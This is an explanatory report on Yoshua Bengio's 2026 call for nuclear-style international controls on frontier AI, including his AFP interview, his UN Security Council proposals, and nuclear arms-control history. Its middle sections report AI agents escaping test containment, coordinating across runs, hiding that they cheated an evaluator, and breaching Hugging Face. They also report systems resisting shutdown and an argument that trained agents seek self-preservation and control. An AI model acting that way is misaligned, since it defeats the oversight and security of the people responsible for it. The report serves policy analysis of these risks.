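# Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 call for international controls on AI like those on nuclear arms

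## The September 2026 interview and the nuclear controls it invoked

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the University of Montreal who helped develop deep learning, the method of training large layered networks on data that underlies nearly all current AI. On 15 September 2026 he told the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) that humanity was losing control of AI, and he likened the challenge to that of nuclear weapons. The systems at issue are mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. No treaty limits how powerful those models may become. States have been limiting nuclear weapons by treaty since the 1960s, with mixed success, and many people have proposed that they do something similar for AI. The phrase about guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls in AFP's opening sentence is the agency's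 wording, not Bengio's.

### Bengio and LawZero

Bengio founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He began worrying about AI fairly late. In 2012 he said a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, which made him realise that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence, once thought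 to be decades or even centuries away. He later supervised the first International AI Safety Report and presented it in Paris in February 2025, according to an AFP story in The Standard, *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an alternative to AI agents. Most companies are now developing agents, which take actions on their own, such as running programs or using websites, to finish a task. In the 2025 talk Bengio argued that agents bring risks of deception and self-preservation, and he proposed a system called Scientist AI that would try to understand the world without pursuing anything in it. LawZero means to build it without goals or memory and to use it as a check on other models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The reasoning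 is that a system without goals has no motive to mislead its overseers, so people could trust its judgement of what an agent is about to do.

Bengio gave the interview in a month of alarm about AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that employees had resigned from major AI companies, warning of threats to human life, and that several researchers from large developers had said AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. AI agents had added to the alarm, especially after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of them had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reports that the large AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown the day before Bengio spoke. The day after he spoke, Canada and Germany announced that they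 would fund LawZero.

AFP reported that award as C$300 million, about US$216 million, split between the two governments, but LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of "up to" that sum. The maximum is far more than the US$30 million that donors reportedly gave at the start. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a declaration in which the two countries had already named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. LawZero plans to spend the money on a Berlin office, more researchers and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

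Bengio therefore had an institutional interest in the subject when he gave the interview, because LawZero develops the kind of monitor that seems more valuable the more people fear AI agents. That interest is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, but it is weak evidence that he adopted them for the money, since he was already warning about loss of control in April 2024, more than a year before LawZero existed. A smaller concern is that two governments are now paying for much of LawZero's growth, although it has described its non-profit structure as a way to insulate it from market and government pressures.

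### What he told AFP

AFP interviewed Bengio in Montreal on Tuesday 15 September and published the interview the next day. The interview's place and date come from the photograph caption in Boursorama's *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026). RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) has the full English text.

According to AFP, the main threat Bengio sees is AI agents acting autonomously. He warned of a situation in which agents "have the ability to get through cybersecurity barriers and enter any company". *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which he had published on his website four days earlier, described agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. In this debate, loss of control means that AI systems act against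 the wishes of the people responsible for them, and that those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The incidents Bengio described are clearer examples of agents acting against people's wishes than of people being unable to stop or correct them.

He also described harms that require no break-in. An agent might form a personal connection with somebody and "persuade humans to act in ways that suit it", which AFP linked to sweeping consequences for democracies. In the longer term, he said, AI might no longer need human beings to do real things in the physical world, and then "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". He acknowledged that this was an extreme and gave the milder example of a banking system that stops working, which would be "still very, very serious".

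These harms are connected by how much an AI system depends on people. As long as it needs people to act for it, it has to hire, trick or persuade them, and they can refuse or raise the alarm, which is why persuasion matters. The extreme case begins when it no longer needs them. On Quebec television on 20 September, Bengio gave an example between these two cases, in which AI designs viruses and convinces humans to help spread them, according to *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant* (Lepage-Boily, 2026).

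It is unclear from the interview how likely Bengio thinks any of this is, and AFP reported no probability or date. The television host asked him about a former employee of the AI company Anthropic who had said that AI could kill us all by the end of the decade, and whether an "AI-pocalypse" was under way. Bengio hesitated and answered "Peut-être" (perhaps), then added that people had to deal with the problem and understand it better. His reply treats catastrophe as a real possibility but does not predict it. If the example of a paralysed banking system is already serious enough to act on, the argument for controls does not depend on extinction being probable.

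Bengio told AFP that the international community must understand the power it is bringing into the world, and that this power "must be governed through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He said society needs time to set these up. According to AFP, he also stressed that every firm must comply with future restrictions, the dominant US companies in particular. He named no existing treaty as a template and proposed no new agency. He set out a programme eight days later in his address to the UN Security Council.

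### His words and the agency's

AFP sold the story to newspapers in several languages, and the versions differ at the two points that people are most likely to quote.

The first is the nuclear comparison. AFP's English lead paraphrased Bengio as saying that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Much further down, the agency quoted him directly as calling AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge". The Portuguese text, in Estado de Minas' *'Estamos perdendo o controle', diz à AFP pioneiro da IA Yoshua Bengio* (2026), also uses paraphrase when it refers to protective measures similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. The French lead is more cautious. In Le Nouvelliste's *IA : "on perd le contrôle", rencontré en garde le pionnier Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio calls for "garde-fous" (guardrails) in the face of an "enjeu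 international" (international issue). AFP put both expressions in quotation marks and did not link either to nuclear weapons.

Bengio probably used the word "guardrails" and made the nuclear comparison himself, but AFP wrote the sentence that joins them. "Garde-fous" in French and "democratic safeguards" in English may even be versions of the same remark. In that case, Bengio meant democratic guardrails, and AFP supplied the link to arms control. This is a guess, because AFP's English story does not give the language of the interview.

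The paraphrase is reasonable, because Bengio compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for treaties in the next sentence, which invites people to think of nuclear treaties. But it is stronger than the quotation. With "a bit like," Bengio compares two problems that are too large for any country to deal with alone. The paraphrase, "similar to nuclear arms controls," compares their solutions. Some people who object to the nuclear model accept the first comparison but reject the second.

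The second difference concerns the headline, "We're losing control". In English, Bengio says there is a reason that companies are saying AI is going too fast, and the next clause, "that we're losing control", reads as another thing the companies say. In Portuguese, that clause is the reason ("é que nós estamos perdendo o controle"), so the claim is Bengio's own. The French has only a comma between the two halves and could be read either way. The difference matters little, because AFP's summaries in all three languages attribute the view to Bengio, and he called the agents in the recent incidents "uncontrolled" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

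Attribution became even less accurate as the story spread. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) printed AFP's text under a box of key facts. The box credits Bengio with pointing to the Hugging Face breach and reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating a standards body, but in AFP's text both statements are the agency's own background.

The interview commits Bengio to four claims: people are losing control of AI; the problem is international in something like the way that nuclear weapons are; treaties must be part of the answer, along with institutions and democratic checks; and society needs more time than the present pace allows. It does not commit him to copying any particular nuclear agreement. The nuclear comparison was not new. University Affairs took the headline of its 2024 profile, about the AI Hiroshima that has not yet happened,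 from a quotation.

### What nuclear arms control consists of

Arms control means agreements between states that limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Over some sixty years, states have built up separate arrangements for nuclear weapons that govern who may have them, where nuclear material goes, how many weapons there are, whether anyone may test them, and who may sell nuclear equipment. A proposal to control AI "like nuclear weapons" could refer to any of these.

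The widest is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. Non-proliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to states or groups that do not have it. Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members agree not to have nuclear weapons and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

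The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that the states without nuclear weapons keep their side of the agreement. It does this through safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which it makes sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. (These are unrelated to the "democratic safeguards" of the interview.) A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, backed by seals and cameras. The method works because the material is scarce, physical and measurable. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium, for example, as roughly the amount that makes a first bomb possible. In 1992 its inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had admitted. They could report this, and the matter went to the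 UN Security Council, but they could not make North Korea stop.

Such safeguards do little about existing arsenals, which Washington and Moscow began negotiating limits on in 1972. Their most recent treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads on long-range missiles or assigned to heavy bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, and each could inspect the other's bases up to eighteen times a year. The limit applied to deployed weapons partly because missiles, submarines and bombers are large enough to count. It did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026.

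Test bans limit weapons less directly. A government that cannot explode a new type of warhead has less reason to trust that it works, so a ban slows development without anyone having to count weapons. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It has not entered into force because too few of the required states have ratified it, but a worldwide network of sensors already monitors for the shock waves and airborne radioactive traces that a test gives off.

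The last instrument controls trade. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Members keep common lists of sensitive materials and equipment and agree to sell the most sensitive items only under conditions that normally include IAEA safeguards in the buying country. Each government applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law, and suppliers outside the group can ignore them.

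All these arrangements depend on verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Some are much harder to verify than others. A seismometer can detect a nuclear test on another continent without the tester's permission, but counting warheads requires one nuclear power to let the other's inspectors onto its bases.

### Two things that are easily confused with it

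Licensing nuclear power stations is different from controlling nuclear arms, though the two are easy to confuse because both are called "nuclear" and involve the IAEA. Under licensing, a system may be built or sold only after an authority approves it. In the United States, a company that wants to run a reactor must submit its design and safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and get approval before building or operating the plant. The commission then inspects the plant and can order a shutdown. Licensing aims to prevent accidents, and it applies to firms within a government's jurisdiction, which the government can fine or close. Arms control deals with deliberate acts by states, and no higher authority can withdraw a licence from the United States or Russia. The IAEA publishes safety standards for power stations, but each national regulator is responsible for enforcing them.

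Many proposals for AI resemble reactor licensing more than the New START treaty. A government could require an AI company to prove a model safe before release without consulting any other country. Bengio spoke to AFP about treaties, which are a form of arms control, but he also insisted that all firms comply with restrictions, which is a matter of regulating companies. AFP's phrase "nuclear arms controls" covers only the treaties.

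The use of AI inside nuclear command systems is also a separate issue. The worry is that a military might let software interpret warnings of an attack, or even take part in a decision to launch, and that an error could start a war. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a commitment restricts one use of AI but not its development, so both countries could honour it while their companies trained models of any power. Bengio did not raise the matter with AFP. His comparison treats AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons even if it is never connected to them.

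## What Bengio asks governments to do

Eight days after the AFP interview, on 23 September 2026, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in New York. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting, and the heads of three AI companies also spoke. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, described it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio asked governments to agree that nobody, including states, should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Most of the detail in the speech concerns licensing and the other rules for companies.

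### The threats he named

Bengio told the Council that the world faces three threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control. He described each in only a few words, but he had said more about them before. He had already briefed the Council on 24 September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN's summary of that debate lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation as forms of malicious use, and describes the power AI might concentrate as economic, political or military.

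Misuse of AI is an international problem. In an interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, Bengio described someone in one country designing a model that is open to dangerous misuse, and someone in a second country using it to attack a third. The third country's laws do not reach either person.

Concentrated power is a threat even if AI works as its owners intend, because the owners may be few and may use it against everyone else. Bengio has the same worry about his own research. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method of building AI could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero's board was there partly to stop its work from becoming "a tool of domination".

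It is hard to guard against both misuse and concentrated power, because the obvious way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists is to limit it to very few people, who then gain power over everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts a similar bargain by letting five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to most others. Bengio does not accept that bargain for AI. He asked for restrictions on developers and for a "real global dialogue" on how to develop the technology for the public good, but he did not explain how a dialogue would bind the companies and countries that now make the decisions.

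### The breach of Hugging Face

His evidence for the third threat, loss of control, comes from the summer of 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got past the network restrictions that confined them, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

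Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days when it reconstructed the intrusion. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. The damage Hugging Face first disclosed was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. It also reported that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

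Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the UN panel that examined the breach. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess AI outside the military domain. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, published before the breach became public, the panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, as Rudaw reported.

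Bengio co-chairs the panel, so its brief on the breach is not independent confirmation of his views. The facts in the brief are better supported, because they come from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, neither of which gains from exaggerating the breach's severity, and from an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

The meaning of these facts is more open to dispute. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The panel said the immediate lesson was about the neglect of basic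 cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that companies' current training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, break their safety rules and hide what they have done.

There is good evidence of neglect. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and set aside ordinary corporate liability.

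Bengio answered this kind of objection in the essay he published twelve days before the speech. He wrote that developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then adjust it by trial and error to make behaviour judged good more likely. The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a system may take them although nobody asked it to, and a more capable system is better at finding such steps. He added that describing the systems this way did not absolve the developers, who chose to train them like this. On his account, better containment of the tests would have removed the environment that allowed the breach, but the agents would have had the same goals and skills.

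Tucker and colleagues' disagreement with Bengio would give them little reason to oppose licensing, insurance and compulsory reporting, which are remedies for careless companies. It matters more for the ban and for research into safer designs, because both depend on the belief that good security practice will not be enough.

The breach was also not a full loss of control, because people stopped these agents. The panel warned that this does not guarantee people could stop more capable ones, and it gave no probability or date for any severe outcome. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the recent incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control, which seems about right if "preview" means an early sign rather than the loss of control itself.

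### A ban that includes states

In the single sentence of his speech that most resembles arms control, Bengio called for a collective agreement against building any AI capable of "large-scale harm", with "no one, no company and no country" exempt. This rule is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its obvious counterpart, because it makes no exception for countries that are already ahead. In this respect it is closer to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. That treaty forbids the weapons to all its members, but none of the nine states that have them has joined.

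Taken literally, the sentence would forbid almost any very capable system, because almost any could cause large-scale harm in some circumstances. The next sentence of the speech narrows this by requiring developers to satisfy independent experts that both training and deploying the system are safe. Together, the two sentences probably amount to a ban on systems that developers cannot show to be safe.

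### Proof of safety and a licence

Bengio wants the experts to check a system twice, as American law has traditionally required for nuclear reactors. A reactor's owner needs a construction permit before building it and an operating licence before running it. For AI, the equivalent of construction is the training run, in which a model learns from data. Training a frontier model uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

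The check before training addresses harm that a model could cause before its release, since companies use their models internally long before the public sees them. Bengio and Stix (2025) warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that this private development was a serious threat to society. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were still in training and testing, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

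The demand for proof could also amount to a moratorium on training more powerful models. Bengio told the Council that the companies admit catastrophic risks and offer "no convincing technical solutions". If he is right, no company could pass the test today, and a strict regulator would have to refuse every application until somebody found a convincing way to show safety. This would suit Bengio, who told AFP that society needs time, but it is much more restrictive than the licensing of medicines and aircraft, whose makers know how to pass their tests.

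### Insurance and the reporting of incidents

He also wants compulsory liability insurance, again on the model of medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for the damage an accident causes, even if it was not at fault, and must carry insurance or other financial security. In the United States, the owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

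Insurance gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, since an insurer can charge a reckless customer more or turn it away. If a company needed insurance to keep its licence and couldn't get it, it would have to stop. But governments had to cap what nuclear operators owe, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers of frontier AI would face the same difficulty, with a much shorter record of accidents to help them set prices. Insurance could work well for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it can do little about the extreme outcomes that worry Bengio most.

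Bengio asked that developers monitor and report all incidents, and that countries adopt a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Nuclear power already has both. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states agreed on a convention that requires them to notify other states of an accident whose radioactivity may cross a border. Since 1990 they have also had an international scale with seven levels, so that events of the same severity should get the same rating everywhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a reason to want a similar system for AI. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' earlier escapes, somebody outside the company might have asked questions before July about the warning signs it missed.

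Reporting is probably the easiest of his measures to adopt, because it does not require anyone to stop building anything.

### Independent science and safer designs

Bengio asked for "true scientific independence" from the AI companies. Congress set a precedent for this in 1974 when it broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. The panel Bengio co-chairs also has an international counterpart in the scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1955. The committee's findings on fallout helped lead to the 1963 test ban. For AI, independence depends partly on access, since the companies hold the models and records that outside scientists would need.

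His last measure is joint work on AI that is "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements". The closest nuclear parallel is perhaps the conversion of research reactors. Many once ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb, and since 1978 an American-led programme has been replacing it with fuel that cannot. The converted reactors can still be used for research, but their fuel is much less useful to a thief.

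LawZero is trying to do something comparable for AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". LawZero plans to make the system an honest predictor by changing the training objective and how the data is processed, without trial-and-error training. It would then use the same mathematics to build an agent from that predictor. This goes further than LawZero's original proposal, which was a monitor without goals. The comparison with reactor fuel is weakest here, because engineers already knew that the substitute fuel would work, whereas nobody has yet built an honest agent that can match frontier AI. LawZero also stands to gain more directly from this measure than from the others Bengio proposes.

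Most of these measures, especially licensing and insurance, belong to civil nuclear regulation, whereas the ban is an obligation between states. Bengio has given a reason for the heavy emphasis on companies. When an interviewer asked him whether AI was like missiles and nuclear weapons, he called them analogies and said that one of the big differences was the money to be made, according to a machine transcript by CEOInterviews. The transcript is garbled here, but he seems to have meant that AI is much more profitable, so companies have a commercial incentive to keep developing it that has no real equivalent in bomb-making.

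The two kinds of measure also depend on each other. If only one country licenses frontier AI strictly, a company elsewhere can build what that country has refused. If states agree on a ban but do not regulate their firms, they have no way to enforce it.

### His answer to the companies that say they are racing

AI companies often say they would like to slow down but cannot while their rivals carry on. Bengio told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices, and that everybody loses it. He said the companies can slow down, but that the world should not count on them to do so.

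Bengio, who had heard the companies' side directly, told Fortune in January that many leaders of the large AI companies shared his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything good with AI. In an open letter of 8 October, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he set out two versions of the argument for staying at the frontier. One is that China must not be first to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems develop their own successors. The other is each American company's belief that only it would use such a system morally. He rejected both, arguing that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

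This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that winning the race would bring safety, because being first to have a system one cannot control brings little advantage. It is a weaker answer to a company that says its own pause would change nothing, because a race can consist entirely of choices and still be one that no single participant can end. Bengio's own historical example, the Baruch plan of 1946, illustrates the difficulty. Under the plan, the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control. According to the letter, the plan was undone by a race "that neither side would step out of first", which is much the same way the companies describe their own position.

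Bengio's remark that the world should not count on the companies in effect concedes that they may be unable or unwilling to stop alone. The case for government action is strongest here, because a rule that binds all of them at once removes the excuse that others would continue.

### How the programme developed

In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt in the development of more powerful AI systems. Two months later, he endorsed a one-sentence declaration that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the Journal of Democracy article *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) then argued for an international network of research laboratories to work on safe AI and on AI for defence against "rogue" systems. LawZero now does some of that work as a single organisation.

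In September 2025 Bengio backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. In October he and Hinton joined more than 1,500 signatories in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* (2025). They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The safety condition resembles the test he later put to the Security Council, except that it relied on a scientific consensus instead of a panel of experts.

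Before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, Bengio said he expected no treaties to come out of it, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026). He still thought that informal coordination at such meetings was useful and that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". He also said he had grown more hopeful about cooperation as evidence of the risks accumulated.

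In his 2025 speech to the Council, according to the UN, Bengio asked for much more research on safe AI and for substantial government oversight and control. In his speech to the Council a year later, he specified the forms that oversight should take.

By October, though, Bengio did not believe that sufficient regulation was on track to arrive in time, even while the frontier companies were asking for it. He said so in the letter to researchers at those companies, and urged those who put safety first to resign. In 2024, he and Hinton had endorsed a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked the companies to be more open about risks (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Now he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

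He admitted that there were real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. He also used the letter partly to recruit, writing that LawZero lacked time "and people like you" and had a plan to secure billions more in funding. His view had not softened by 24 November, when CBS News published an interview titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

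### What he left open

Bengio's speech to the Council was short and left most details of the controls for others to work out. He offered no treaty text and did not say whether governments should write a new agreement, extend an existing one or start with a few willing countries. The UN panel reviewed practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options, but its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its brief makes no recommendations.

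Bengio also did not propose a test in the speech that would tell a company in advance whether it needed a licence. "Large-scale harm" describes what a system might do, but a regulator would have to decide which systems to examine before anyone knew what they could do. One common suggestion is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, but Bengio did not propose one.

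Bengio also left the "independent experts" undefined. They might work for national regulators or for an international inspectorate like the IAEA's. He did not say who would appoint or pay them, or whether they could enter a data centre in a country that objected. He did say, in a talk excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI arms race*, that treaty discussions must include how to make compliance verifiable.

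Finally, Bengio named no penalties. A government can fine a company or withdraw its licence, but it is much less clear what would happen to a country that broke the ban. In the nuclear system, such cases go to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves.

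## The case for controlling AI as nuclear weapons are controlled

Bengio told AFP that AI is an international challenge "a bit like" nuclear weapons, but he did not say which nuclear agreement governments should copy. Scholars have studied that question for years. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Bengio co-wrote two of the papers she discusses, one on international institutions for AI and one on governing computing power. Politicians also make the comparison, including the French foreign minister, who has likened AI to the atom. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison everywhere in government rhetoric and the press, but she thinks it is misdirecting AI policy.

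The argument for nuclear-style controls runs roughly like this:

1. The danger from AI crosses borders, and no state can contain it alone.
2. Rival states have limited a dangerous technology before, without trusting each other.
3. Frontier AI depends on a scarce physical input with few suppliers, as a bomb depends on enriched uranium or plutonium.
4. An international agency can therefore watch that input and raise the alarm when somebody misuses it.

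If all of this is true, states can agree on limits and check that others keep them. Whether nuclear-style controls suit frontier AI depends largely on its characteristics. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concluded that such controls may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to acquire, he thought the rules for genetic engineering might be a better guide.

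### Why one country's rules are not enough

Bengio has pointed out that a company in one country can train a model that somebody in a second country uses to attack a third. An AI agent that escapes its operators can try to break into computers anywhere on the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years. Its *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty describes the situation as a coordination problem. Nobody gains from building a machine that turns on its makers, but AI is useful and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to keep developing it.

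This argument is persuasive about misuse. Whether it is persuasive about the destruction of humanity depends on how likely one thinks that is, and experts disagree widely. The claim that "no state can contain it alone" is also a little too strong at the moment. Nearly all frontier AI comes from companies in the United States and China, so either government could remove a good part of the danger by restraining its own firms, but neither can restrain the other's. The problem therefore looks rather like the early nuclear age, when an agreement between Washington and Moscow covered most of the world's warheads, and a useful treaty could begin with only the United States and China.

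### Kennedy's forecast and the record since

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The nuclear-policy specialist Carl Robichaud writes in the Asterisk essay *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that Kennedy was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973.

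China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built its weapons later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, the other four countries on McNamara's list, never built any. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency counted ten more potential nuclear states, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to acquire weapons.

Comparing Kennedy's figure of 25 with the actual nine is a slightly unfair measure of success, because he was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen without one. McNamara's list is a better test because it named countries and a date, and half of those countries never built a bomb.

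Several states have also given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa is the only one to have built its own bombs and then given them all up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. They are weaker examples, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes and Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has made the deal look poor. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes before producing a usable weapon, and Libya gave up its secret programme in 2003.

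The record on existing arsenals is less impressive. The world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972, when Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement to limit missiles, and the total rose to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen by more than 80 per cent, to about 12,000. Treaties contributed to that fall, especially the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START agreement, which cut long-range forces. But the Cold War was ending at the same time, and in 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

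The trend has reversed again. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the expiry of New START without a successor, a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that ended without consensus, and France's plan to enlarge its arsenal. It expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system in a world of three nuclear "peers".

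The claim that rivals can agree without trusting each other is the strongest part of the case. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement less than three weeks after American aircraft mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong with Soviet ships in it. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, notes in a brief that the two powers reached such agreements despite mistrust and even active conflict. China usually stayed out, but its forces were too small to upset the limits. An AI agreement would have to include China, because it is the second power in the field.

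So nuclear history gives good support for keeping a technology from those who lack it, but weaker support for restraining those who already have it. The difference matters for Bengio's ban, which makes no exception for those in the lead.

### How much credit the treaties deserve

Treaties are only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. The Asterisk essay credits a combination of security guarantees, international controls, pressure backed by sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the weapons.

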